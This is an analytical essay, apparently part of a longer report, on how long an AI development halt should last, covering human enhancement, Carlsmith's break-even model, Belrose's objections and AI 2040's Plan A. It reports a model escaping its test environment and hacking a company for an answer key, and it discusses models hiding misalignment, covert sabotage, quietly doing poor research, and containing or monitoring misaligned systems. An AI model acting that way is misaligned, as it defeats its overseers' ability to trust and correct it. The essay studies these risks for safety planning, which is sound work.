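Supporters of enhancement admit that the timing looks much worse without a halt. Denecke and Korpan think there is a more than 50% chance that AI takes over the world before the first enhanced generation grows up. They still want the work to start now, because nobody has another backup plan if alignment proves too hard. Benson-Tilsen has argued that bringing enhancement forward by ten years is worthwhile even if it is 40 or 50 years away, since nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. The commenter on *New cause area* found this only partly convincing, and would instead build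 aligned AI first and let it develop enhancement. That order makes sense only to someone who thinks today's researchers, perhaps with AI's help, can solve alignment, a hope Carlsmith partly shares.

### Would enhanced people make AI safer?

Parents and governments could not, or at least should not, assign enhanced children to alignment research. If 10,000 were born each year and 2% of them chose the field, it would gain 200 researchers a year. That would matter a great deal if each were as able as Einstein. But a new and controversial procedure would probably lead to far fewer than 10,000 births a year at first.

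Some people with enhanced intelligence might work on making AI more capable. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* is devoted to this objection. Capabilities work is easier to divide among many people than alignment work, because they can run experiments in parallel and combine their results. Alignment researchers must first understand why earlier approaches failed, and they learn less from experiments. Many moderately enhanced people would therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment, which would gain most from a few extremely able people.

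A halt would block only part of this. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes large training runs, which regulators can find by looking for data centers, from theoretical research that people can do on ordinary computers. Greater intelligence should help most with theory. If enhanced theorists found a way to train powerful AI with a thousandth of the compute, limits like those in the MIRI draft would no longer protect anyone. The draft does restrict such research, but it would be much harder to police than chips, especially if the researchers were more intelligent than the inspectors.

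Benson-Tilsen's main reply is that more capable people would understand the danger better. If nearly all of the most capable people warned against building superintelligence, others would find it harder to dismiss them as ignorant. A society with millions of geniuses working on cancer and aging would also have less reason to gamble on AI. And hardly anyone thinks making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger, so it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest.

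The last argument is weaker than it looks, since institutions have adapted to people as they are now, and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them. The evidence about the first argument is also discouraging. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* observed that several million people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. The reader concluded that good judgment about strategy has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Someone replied that enhancement would have to come with a good upbringing and perhaps with changes to other traits. But nobody has a test for wisdom as good as an IQ test, so companies cannot select for it.

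Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group charged with creating superintelligence might try to seize power. To guard against this, they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in a well-designed institution. This would be sensible for adults, but the methods for enhancing adults are the least likely to work. Embryos can't be chosen for altruism in the same way because they have no record of behavior to judge.

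Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks limiting it to approved people would be largely impractical and ethically very fraught. Open access would partly address the worry about inequality, but the first users would still be rich, although supporters expect laboratory-made eggs to make the procedure cheaper than current fertility treatment. Polygenic scores also predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. The commercial score described above keeps about two-thirds of its effect among African Americans. Open access would also let people who want to build AI enhance themselves or their children.

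Children cannot consent to changes in their DNA, though they don't consent to the genes they inherit naturally either, and the same methods could make them healthier. But parents who hoped their child would help save the world might put the child under great pressure. Governments would also have to relax restrictions on germline editing while asking the public to accept new ones on AI, and some voters might wonder why they should trust one dangerous technology more than the other.

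Even the best theorists would eventually have to switch on a real system. Einstein had some evidence to work from, and physicists could test relativity without risking the planet. A better theory of alignment would make the first attempt at superintelligence less dangerous, and it might help researchers choose which smaller experiments to run. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for researchers who succeed whenever they expect to, and nobody knows whether any amount of intelligence can make a person that reliable.

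Governments would also have to decide whether to believe the enhanced humans. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to end a halt on the word of the other's geniuses. Each country would probably want its own enhanced advisers, who could at least question one another. If the advisers failed to solve alignment, they might still help design better treaties and institutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*.

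### Time for philosophy

Some advocates of a long halt want time to work on philosophical problems as well as alignment. An AI that reliably did what people asked could still lead to a terrible future if people asked for the wrong things, and philosophers do not agree on what makes a future good or how to settle such questions. Benson-Tilsen chose a target of seven SDs partly out of a belief that creating superintelligence raises philosophical problems too hard for anyone now alive to solve within a few decades.

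In a discussion with other supporters of a pause, one advocate used a simple model to show why a long wait might be worthwhile. Suppose that a problem has a 50% chance of being solved correctly with no pause, and that every ten years of waiting halves the chance of failure. The chance of success is then 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so most of the benefit comes early. But if a good future requires solving four independent problems of this kind, the chance of solving all four is 6% with no pause, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty. The second decade then adds slightly more to the chance of success than the first. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who sees many unsolved problems would want a longer halt than someone who sees only alignment. The advocate also expected each new generation of enhanced people to speed up the work.

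The opposing view is that AI systems could do the philosophy too. If developers can train them to reason as well as the best human philosophers, the systems would work much faster than humans, and they might advise political leaders who would otherwise not reflect at all. This training would be difficult because people judge philosophical progress mainly by whether an argument convinces them, whereas a mathematician can check a proof. It may therefore be easier to train an AI to be convincing than to be right. Enhanced humans could also be persuasive and wrong, though they would probably take longer to persuade everyone.

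## What more calendar time does for alignment research

During the first decades of a halt, people no smarter than those alive today would do the alignment research, unless AI systems take over the work, as in AI 2040's Plan A. The halt would give these researchers more years to work, and how long it should last depends largely on how much each year lowers the risk from the superintelligence that somebody eventually builds.

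### Time and the other inputs

After MIRI's team announced its draft agreement, one critic asked the team to be clearer about what it wanted to maximize. Alignment researchers need time, but they also need talented colleagues, money, compute for experiments, and capable AI models to study and use as assistants. The critic thought a year with stronger models could be much more useful than a year without them. On this view, a halt that gives researchers thirty years but freezes their other resources may be a bad choice.

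More people can make up for fewer years only if they can work in parallel. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment would take the present field 30 years, and that 12 of those years consist of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. A field ten times as large could do the other 18 years of work in 1.8 years, so the whole job would take 13.8 years. Even an unlimited number of researchers could not finish in less than 12 years. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Nobody knows how much of alignment research is sequential.

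Theory is probably the most sequential part of alignment research. Ten teams that share a mistaken assumption will all get stuck in the same place, and adding ten more may not help until somebody notices the mistake.

Training new researchers also takes years, because beginners learn from the few people who are experienced. At a 2026 meeting, leaders of work on existential risk broadly agreed that AI safety lacks talent more than money. A field that doubled every four years would be almost six times as large after a decade. But alignment attracts people partly because AI is advancing so quickly, and a halt might make the subject seem less urgent.

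Some of the slow work is more practical. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that AI developers could need years to build good enough information security. Without it, thieves could copy a model and later find ways to make it more dangerous.

A long track record requires both years and new models. Keeping five successive generations of models honest is better evidence that a method works than keeping one model honest for five years. Under a complete halt there would be no new generations.

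Experiments on deception depend most on having strong models, because weak models lie poorly and a method that catches them may miss a model that lies better. In one kind of experiment, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can discover it. In Plan A, as Scott Alexander describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), researchers would similarly create misaligned models under very tight security and watch what they do.

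Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from the numbers inside it. It needs large models because an explanation that works for a small model may not work for a large one. But large models already exist, and researchers are a long way from understanding them. If a halt left these researchers short of anything, it would mostly be compute and colleagues, which are easier to supply than a new generation of models.

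### Belrose's case against waiting

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a halt would make alignment research worse. Engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first try, so they observe what it does, correct it and look again. Belrose thinks this feedback loop is the core of alignment, and that a halt would break it by restricting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align pretty well.

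Part of the argument is that the loop works unusually well for AI. Developers can read and change every connection in a neural network, which parents and teachers cannot do with a child's brain. The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to all the connections would most improve the model's performance on a chosen measure, makes that change and repeats. Belrose expects this process to remove even a secret plan to harm people, because the process favors simple solutions and such a plan does nothing to improve performance. If this is right, developers should keep building slightly better models and correcting them, using well-tested models from each generation to help align the next.

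The other part is historical. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran a few toy experiments. MIRI led much of the theoretical work and has since said that its efforts failed. Another prominent program was Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which an AI must help a person while still learning what the person wants. Belrose says most people now consider this work largely irrelevant to modern AI. He calls this period the last "pause" and predicts that another would bring a research "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

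The history is good evidence against relying on theory alone, but it is weaker evidence against a halt, because researchers would still have every model built before the halt began. In 2023, a month after Belrose's essay appeared, Karnofsky wrote that people could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment from the models of the day. The best models have become far more capable since, so a halt that began now would leave researchers with much better models to study than the halt Belrose argued against would have.

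How much researchers can still learn from existing models depends on what counts as alignment. Users can trick a model into giving harmful answers, but Belrose treats this as a separate problem, since people can also trick a well-meaning human assistant. Apart from such failures, Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned. One critic replied that training may only teach a model to play a nicer character without changing its underlying goals. Anyone who shares that worry will think existing models offer years of work, starting with how to tell whether training has changed a model's goals or only the character it plays.

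The critic also objected to how Belrose used MIRI's failure. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, early attempts would probably have failed anyway, so their failure does not show that the problem is easy or that current methods are better. This seems right, but it does little to help the case for a long halt, since theorists who failed to solve the problem in a decade or more could easily fail for another.

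A halt could also give alignment research more people and compute. Carlsmith notes that a developer that drops out of the race can put more of its resources into safety, and in a worldwide halt every developer could do so. Engineers who know how to run large training experiments have many of the skills alignment experiments require, and the data centers already exist. But AI companies pay for those engineers and data centers largely because they expect to sell better models. If a halt prevented them from building better models, their investors might prefer to cut costs, and many of the engineers might move to other industries. Governments would probably have to pay for the research.

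The restrictions of a halt could also slow alignment research. Belrose expects safety researchers to need official approval during a pause, because their experiments might reveal how to make AI more capable, and compares the likely delay to the one the US Food and Drug Administration imposes on medical research. The risk that safety experiments will advance capabilities is real, since the same discovery often improves both. For example, training models on human feedback made them better behaved and also much more useful.

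These replies do not answer one part of Belrose's argument, which is that some failures may appear only in models stronger than any that exist when the halt begins. More years with the old models would not reveal those failures, which is why the critic of MIRI wanted researchers to have stronger models. Developers would first test whether each new model could get past its safeguards if it tried.

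Such a plan works only if there are models strong enough to teach researchers something new but too weak to escape. In another online exchange, one participant argued that models' research skills had been improving faster than their behavior had been getting worse or their ability to commit covert sabotage had been growing. If that continues, there should be time to learn from them. Another participant expected models to become dangerous before they sped up alignment research much, and replied that the harmlessness of today's models is little evidence about stronger ones. The first participant conceded that good tests of alignment did not yet exist, and without them the disagreement is hard to settle.

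Karnofsky favors something like Carlsmith's series of gates, which would provide both more years and better models. If everyone shared Karnofsky's views, the world would pause until it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, go that far, and pause again. Karnofsky thinks this could plausibly take decades or more. It would also require a science of AI good enough to detect dangerous abilities early, so researchers would have to develop one during the first pause.

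### When another year is worth its cost

Carlsmith's break-even test compares each year's gain in safety with the yearly rate of death (0.75%) or of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI (0.1%). The 0.1% corresponds to about 10% over a century, which is rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%.

Let *r*(*t*) be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if people build it after waiting *t* years, and let *b* be the yearly background risk that a safe one would remove. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as

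−d*r*/d*t* > *b*.

Waiting another year is justified only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the background risk adds in that year. The size of the AI risk matters much less than its rate of change. Even a 99% chance of catastrophe would be no reason to wait if waiting did nothing to reduce it, although it would be an excellent reason to look for another way to reduce it.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that the risk starts at 40% and halves every ten years, so that

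*r*(*t*) = 0.4 × 2^(−*t*/10).

The risk then falls each year by about 6.9% of whatever remains (ln 2 divided by 10). In the first year it falls by almost 2.8 percentage points, far more than either background rate. After about 19 years the fall slows to 0.75 points a year, so further delay is no longer worthwhile for someone who counts individual deaths. For someone who counts threats to civilization, that point comes after about 48 years, when the fall slows to 0.1 points a year.

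The remaining risk of catastrophe is still 11% after 19 years, and falls to 1.4% after 48. Someone who counted only individual deaths would switch on a superintelligence at 19 years despite the 11% risk, because another year of waiting would lose more lives than it saved on average. Most people would probably refuse. The calculation counts human extinction only as the deaths of everyone alive at the time, and gives no weight to the people who would never be born.

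Alexander describes the same trade-off less formally. As people delay AI to work on alignment, the risk from AI falls while the risk from everything else rises, "until eventually they meet in the middle" and the delay has become too long. Alexander thinks this justifies waiting for "decades and not centuries", which fits the illustration. But the two risks don't have to be equal when the delay ends. The best time to end it is when another year would reduce the risk from AI by only as much as the risk that year brings from everything else. In the illustration, this happens while the risk from AI is still much larger than a year's risk from everything else.

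The result depends heavily on how fast the research goes. The table keeps the starting risk at 40% and changes only how long the risk takes to halve.

| Time for the risk to halve | How long delay pays, counting threats to civilization (0.1% a year) | How long delay pays, counting individual deaths (0.75% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 29 years (0.7% risk left) | 14 years (5% left) |
| 10 years | 48 years (1.4% left) | 19 years (11% left) |
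| 30 years | 96 years (4% left) | 9 years (32% left) |
| 40 years | 112 years (6% left) | No delay pays (40% left) |

Two people could agree that alignment research is slow and still disagree about how long a halt should last. Someone who cares mainly about civilization should want a longer halt, because each added year still does more good than harm, while someone who counts individual deaths should want to end it sooner.

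The starting risk matters too. Belrose put the chance of extinction from alignment failure at only 1–2% while defending the essay online. If the risk started at 2% and halved every ten years, delay would still be worthwhile for almost five years on the civilization count, but not at all on the other. Belrose also thought that a global pause, if it worked, would have a 30–40% chance of ending in tyranny. For someone who believes that, the gain from five years of research is negligible by comparison.

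Progress could also stall. Suppose the risk falls to 28% over five years, as in the first illustration, and then stops falling because researchers have learned all they can from the models they have. Further delay would still have downsides but would no longer reduce the risk, so on either count the halt should end after five years, despite the remaining risk.

This rule covers only the next year, so it can miss an improvement that takes decades to arrive. Suppose the risk is stuck at 28%, but enhanced researchers would cut it to 5% after a 40-year wait. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of happening each year, humanity has about a 96% chance of avoiding them for that long. Its overall chance of a good outcome would rise from 72% to about 91% (0.96 × 0.95), so the wait would be well worth it. But a person alive today would have only about a 74% chance of living through the 40 years,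 and their overall chance of a good outcome would fall from 72% to 70%. In these terms, MIRI's plan makes sense only if enhancement will work and the future matters much more than the people who would die during the wait.

All these figures depend on simplifications, and some of them matter a lot:

- The 0.75% rate is low because the world's population is young. People now alive would age during a long halt, and far more than a quarter of them would die within 40 years. Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence instead assumes a yearly risk of 2.5%, since people now alive have about 40 years left on average, though Carlsmith thinks this is too high. At 2.5%, delay would pay in the main illustration for only about a year and a half.
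- Superintelligence might not remove the background risks. Carlsmith expects that the years after its arrival could still be dangerous, and that it could create new threats. Both would make waiting cheaper than the illustration suggests.
- The background risks may change. Narrower AI tools could lower them during the halt, or AI that people already have could make it easier to create a pandemic. Carlsmith counts the danger of pandemics as a reason to stop earlier, if the world is going to stop at all.
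- Waiting costs something only if superintelligence would otherwise have gone well. With a 40% chance of catastrophe, the expected cost of delay is 60% of the background rate. Including this changes 19 years to about 20 and hardly affects the 48.
- The halt has to hold. If a hidden project is catching up, or if better chips are piling up for everyone to use at once, the danger may grow even as alignment research advances. Belrose calculates that if the performance of chips for a given price kept doubling every 2.5 years, AI hardware would be 16 times as good after ten years and 256 times as good after twenty.

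Despite these doubts, the argument for a short delay holds under most reasonable changes to the numbers. If the risk is substantial and researchers have obvious work to do, each of the first few years should easily reduce it by more than one percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for years, but perhaps not for decades, because people will do the easiest and most useful alignment work first. The argument for a fifty-year halt is much more sensitive to the assumptions. It holds only if people give great weight to future generations, and if research either keeps producing results for decades or makes a large gain late on, for example through enhanced researchers.

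### Estimates of what the years are worth

The most important curve for this question would plot the chance of success against years of delay. During the argument over the MIRI draft, one of Plan A's authors wrote that the team was trying to survey the thinkers it most respected about such a curve. The author expected a substantial gain from having years or decades instead of no time, but gave no figures.

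The survey was about "lead time" that developers spend just as AI is about to become extremely capable. Researchers would have much stronger models to study in that year than in a year of a halt that starts today, and those models would resemble the dangerous ones more closely. A steep curve would therefore support stopping at that point, but it would be weaker evidence about the value of stopping now.

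In a separate exchange, one researcher guessed that a huge amount of fairly ordinary machine learning research, done very well and at the relevant time, might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. At the pace in the main illustration, a tenfold reduction would take 33 years. The researcher was describing a large effort at a particular stage of AI development, so the guess can't be converted into a rate per year. But it suggests that the timing and amount of work may matter as much as the length of the wait. Another participant was baffled that so many people had given up on understanding how to build a safe system properly, which sounds much more like decades of theory.

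Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, is also fairly hopeful that more time would help. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current race will not provide it. Plan A aims for about a decade of slower development. Karnofsky was less sure, and wrote in 2023 that even decades of great effort might or might not be enough, because alignment needs scientific breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. The two positions are compatible if the breakthroughs come from AI systems, but anyone planning a halt that depends on human researchers should probably allow for the possibility that decades won't be enough.

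A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety provides some indirect evidence that more time helps. Respondents who expected AI to take longer to match humans at most jobs tended to give lower estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The correlation was weak, at −0.25, so expected timing accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. An optimistic temperament could also explain both answers. The median risk estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, but the organizers had invited people who already worried about these risks, so the averages are a poor guide to what experts in general think.

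When asked to name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of the same people chose technical AI safety, which ranked tenth out of fourteen. Advocacy and policy ranked much higher. They may have expected low returns from extra technical research, or they may only have thought other work was more neglected.

Time could help even if alignment research made little progress. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that if advanced AI arrives later, its abilities will probably grow more slowly once it does, which would make it easier for institutions to respond. But that argument is about AI that arrives later without a halt. After a halt, the chips that accumulated during it could cancel the benefit unless governments released them gradually.

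During a halt, researchers could at least get better estimates of how much the extra time is worth. Each year, one team could hide dangerous goals in existing models, and another could try to find and remove them. If the success rate kept rising, governments would have a reason to continue the halt. If it stayed flat for several years, they would know that they needed stronger models, different researchers or a new approach. The results would not show how the methods would work on superintelligence, but they would be a better basis than anyone has now for deciding whether to wait another five years.

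## AI 2040's Plan A, in which AI systems do the alignment research

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade probably would not be enough for humans alone to solve alignment. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI systems, each as good as a human researcher and thinking a hundred times as fast, could do it in a few years. Plan A is a proposal for getting to such systems safely. Kokotajlo and five co-authors published it in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is written as a year-by-year story.

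In the story, the US government makes good decisions while other governments follow their own interests. AI 2040 recommends these decisions but does not predict them, and puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. A deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, through two halts with a slowdown between them. The second halt matters most. It begins when AI is already about as capable as the most capable humans, much later than MIRI's halt would.

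### From the deal to the pause

In the story, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. Both fear losing control of AI, and China, which is behind, would also gain from a tie. Neither trusts the other, so each sends inspectors to the other's data centers and to the chip factories. Training stops until both governments are confident that nobody can steal the most capable models, which takes until January 2030. Larsen (2026), one of the co-authors, writes in a follow-up post, *Plan A*, that the governments could stay paused if they were plainly not confident. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so a deal in 2029 could easily come too late.

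In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek resume training stronger models, in monitored data centers and below a ceiling on capabilities. The two governments raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. Each country regulates its own companies, which must make a safety case for what they build. The other governments can check what is happening.

This arrangement reduces the need for a neutral examiner because there are fewer secrets to leak. Companies publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, and keep only the trained models and their customers' conversations private. Carlsmith expected the leading country to resist sharing everything because it would lose its lead, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors want it to lose that lead. They would rather have dozens of companies at the same level than one company or one president in command of an army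 of AIs. They also expect outsiders to notice unsafe practices sooner when companies publish their methods.

Some readers thought that publishing everything would be a mistake. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make spreading it a serious crime. One of the authors replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases.

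Openness was also meant to slow the search for better algorithms, since a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy. Critics answered that a company still benefits from being first. Romeo Dean, another co-author, has conceded on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

AI 2040's Plan A calls for most progress to come from adding chips, because governments can destroy chips but cannot take back published ideas. American companies would build new data centers in Mongolia and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's without bloodshed. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the other's new chips, and the world would lose the extra computing power but keep its alignment research.

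That is a better answer than most to what remains if a halt ends early, but it depends on somebody destroying the chips in time. Larsen cites Tom Davidson, a critic who worries about this overhang and calls the extra chips "dry tinder". Even if the chips were destroyed, a race that restarted in 2037 would probably begin with AI as able as the best humans and with seven years of published methods.

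The second halt begins in the mid-2030s. Companies keep their AI systems in secured data centers and monitor them closely. AI 2040 claims that this can work up to about the level of the most capable humans, even if the systems are misaligned, but that it would fail against superintelligence. One reader could not take seriously the idea that people would still have a choice about handing over power after years among millions of such systems. A co-author replied that if the safeguards proved too weak at that level, governments would need to pause at a lower one. If alignment took more than a couple of years to solve, the pause would be longer.

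The tests therefore matter more than the dates:

| Step | Date in the story | Test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training resumes | January 2030 | Confidence that nobody can steal the best models | The United States and China |
| The ceiling rises | Early 2030s | Safety cases for stronger models | National regulators, with both governments moving the ceiling together |
| Capabilities stop rising | Mid-2030s | The highest level at which the safeguards hold | The United States and China |
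| AIs take over some powers of the state | About 2040 | Near-certainty that the AIs are fully aligned | Governments |
| Superintelligence | 2040 or later | An alignment method that will provably work for superintelligence | In effect, the aligned AIs |

### From the pause to the handover

Initially, nobody would know whether the paused systems were doing honest research or only appearing to, so their first task would be to help people build equally capable but more trustworthy systems. Researchers would use interpretability, better training data and redesigned training to make AIs that are honest and cooperative, though they couldn't guarantee this in every situation. They would then put vast numbers of these AIs to work on the rest of the alignment problem. Alexander speaks of tens of billions of researcher-years.

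The speed of these systems could matter more than their number. In the earlier illustration of Amdahl's law, extra researchers could not shorten 12 years of sequential steps, but researchers who thought a hundred times as fast could do them in about six weeks. They would still have to wait for experiments such as training runs, which faster thinking does not speed up. Plan A would save the most time if thinking is the slow part of alignment research, and much less if the slow part is training and testing large models.

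This work is meant to eventually produce AI that people can understand thoroughly, or even prove safe. In the story, people are sure enough of the AI by about 2040 to hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Politicians would still make policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. AI 2040 favors this handover because it treats human institutions as the main danger by then, since a government could break the deal or start a war.

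Moving on to superintelligence requires a higher standard of proof. In the story, this step comes soon after the handover, but Alexander writes that the timing is only for narrative flow. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should give them that long.

The handover is the weakest step in the plan. "Very certain" describes how people feel about the evidence, and two governments could feel differently. They would also be under the most pressure to be certain when the deal was close to collapse, a bad time to make an irreversible decision. One commenter asked why governments would need to move so fast if the world was as orderly by 2038 as the story describes. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the authors would prefer a slower handover.

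AI 2040 does not present Plan A as safe. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out the plan. If alignment remains unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

### Can AI systems do this research yet?

AI systems already do well at work that resembles METR's coding and optimization tasks, and alignment research includes a lot of such work. They learn less than people do from the same amount of data, but Kokotajlo thinks this matters less in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. But alignment research also requires deciding what to measure and judging which ideas are worth trying, and good results on tasks with checkable answers are weak evidence that AI systems can do this.

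A project with billions of AI researchers would depend less on good judgment, because it could try many ideas and compare the results. That works when people can reliably measure success. It would not help much with a theory about how superintelligence will behave, because nobody can test such a theory in advance.

The systems must also do the work honestly. The interview with 80,000 Hours describes how an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked a separate company to look for an answer key. One incident does not show how often models cheat, or that this one had any goal beyond a good score. But a model that hacks a company for a score might also fake a research result. If an AI quietly did poor work on a problem no human had solved, people might blame the results on the problem's difficulty.

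Plan A also needs AIs that reason well about philosophy, since they are supposed to help people decide what values the aligned systems should have. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the story takes this ability for granted. One author agreed that it might not come by default and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The author hopes people will make progress on it during the years when AI systems have roughly human ability.

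### Would systems this capable be too dangerous to use?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to rely on. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander replies that AI becomes dangerous gradually. Today's systems are slightly misaligned, and people still get useful work from them. He expects alignment to get worse on the way to superintelligence, as systems act more independently, scheme more coherently and face more situations unlike those in their training. Systems as capable as the best humans would be more misaligned than today's, but perhaps not so misaligned that they worked against people all the time. Security measures would have to deal with those that did.

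Plan A relies on the number and speed of its AI researchers, so no single system has to be smarter than the best human scientists, and each could be weak enough to contain. Whether that is enough depends on who is right in the dispute about human enhancement described earlier. If alignment mostly needs a great deal of competent work, billions of fast researchers should make enormous progress. If it needs someone who can recognize a correct theory with almost no evidence, as MIRI believes, then a billion systems at the level of today's best scientists could all be wrong together. They might be more prone to this than human scientists, since copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. AI 2040 proposes that several companies train their systems independently, which should help a little.

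Soares has said that humans and AIs working together would probably settle on wrong answers. He suspects the correct answer is to stop trying to build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would not listen to an AI that told them so. He still calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He also thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development, which he considers more likely to work than Plan A.

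Kokotajlo shares part of this worry. A capable AI that knew it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer had to, so researchers cannot simply run a test and correct the errors they find. He expects that they will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to start over with a different kind of system. He and Soares disagree mostly about whether people would recognize when to stop or start over. Tests with checkable answers cannot settle this, because recognizing that a whole approach has failed takes a different kind of judgment. But models are improving quickly, and those of the mid-2030s may be much better at it than today's.

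### Plan S and the case against waiting longer

AI 2040 compares Plan A with several alternatives. Its authors take Plan S, for "shut it all down", most seriously, and one of them has said that it might be better than Plan A. Larsen describes it as an indefinite halt to progress at the frontier, lasting at least a few years. Versions of Plan S differ in their conditions for starting again, such as progress in alignment, reliable lie detectors, human minds copied into software, or enhanced intelligence.

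AI 2040 favors Plan A mainly because it argues that any deal to halt AI development will probably break down eventually, and a race that resumed after a wasted decade would be no safer than the present one. It also cites the risk of chips hidden from inspectors. Even if both governments behaved honestly, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university could afford the hardware to train a dangerous system, and no inspection scheme could then find every project. Alexander thinks that preventing all such projects might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown, and he would rather finish the alignment research before such steps become necessary.

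Plan A would also give people more reasons to keep the deal. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year during the pause. Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, but a citizens' dividend more than meets everyone's material needs. These forecasts are extreme, and many critics reject them. But even with much slower growth, voters who benefit from AI every year would have less reason to want the agreement ended than voters under Plan S, who would only be asked to wait.

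A commenter asked why Plan S left out human enhancement, since it would give people something to do with the extra time. One of the authors replied that enhancement was only one way the world might be better prepared in a few decades, and that better public understanding or a rule requiring developers to prove their systems safe could also help. The author thought the rise the commenter had in mind, 3 standard deviations across the whole world, would take at least 40 years because most people would wait to see the first enhanced children grow up.

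### Longer halts and fewer chips

One participant in the discussion preferred either a shutdown of more than 25 years or a version of Plan A that works mainly by restricting compute. Under that version, governments would let researchers look for better algorithms but allow far fewer chips, which would slow the research because most of it depends on experiments. The participant thought that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

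The best guess from Larsen's group is that cutting research compute to a tenth would make the final acceleration toward superintelligence about 6 times slower, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8. An acceleration that would have taken one year would then take about six. If each further tenfold cut slowed it by the same factor, stretching that year to between 15 and 30 years would require cutting research compute by a factor of roughly 30 to 80. Such a cut is imaginable, but it would leave AI systems far fewer chips for alignment research.

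Larsen accepts that limiting chips would be easier to enforce than Plan A and would address the "dry tinder" problem. Someone replying in the discussion listed it among about five plans that could compete with the one in the story. People who expect AI systems to solve alignment will see the reduction in compute as a large loss. Another commenter, who trusted only a few theorists who hardly use computers, saw no loss and thought the world should have as little compute as possible.

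A more drastic proposal was to dismantle the chip supply chain. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many of their existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, and disperse the engineers. The proponent expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, giving diplomats time to revive a failed agreement. China's experience gives this estimate some support. Another commenter noted that China has been trying since about 2019 to build its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machine, and that Reuters reported a prototype in 2025 that had not yet made a working chip.

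The proponent doubted that governments could control algorithms at all, and imagined how an attempt might fail. An Indian company publishes an incomplete account of a new technique, and its AI seems slightly smarter afterwards. Complaints reach an understaffed American regulator busy with other matters. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, several companies have copied the technique, and no president wants an international crisis over it. The proponent guessed that such rules could slow progress by at most a factor of two. Factories are easier to find and close. Closing them would crash stock markets, but the proponent expected the opening freeze in Plan A to cause a crash 30 to 50% as large anyway.

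One of AI 2040's authors answered that dismantling the supply chain was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. The author's main doubt was about a secret project with about 100,000 chips. Such a project would matter little under Plan A, where everyone else has far more chips, but it could become the most powerful AI project in a world that had destroyed its chips. By 2040 it might have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The proponent of dismantling thought that spies would probably find such a project, and that its chips would wear out after about five years with no replacements.

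They also disagreed about what the time would be for. Another participant pointed out that much less useful work would get done during the deal without advanced AI. The proponent hoped that the world would improve anyway, and that by 2126 the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Relations could improve that much, but a government could not use that possibility to decide when to resume AI development. The author who worried about the secret project imagined that talks on restarting AI would drag on for years without agreement while that project caught up.

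## Provably safe and non-agentic AI as the product of a halt

Plan A uses its pause to make AI agents trustworthy. An agent is a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, and a misaligned agent has reason to hide its goals. Some researchers would therefore use a halt to build AI whose goals people do not have to take on trust, either because the AI comes with a mathematical proof of safety or because it has no goals.

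### Guaranteed safe AI

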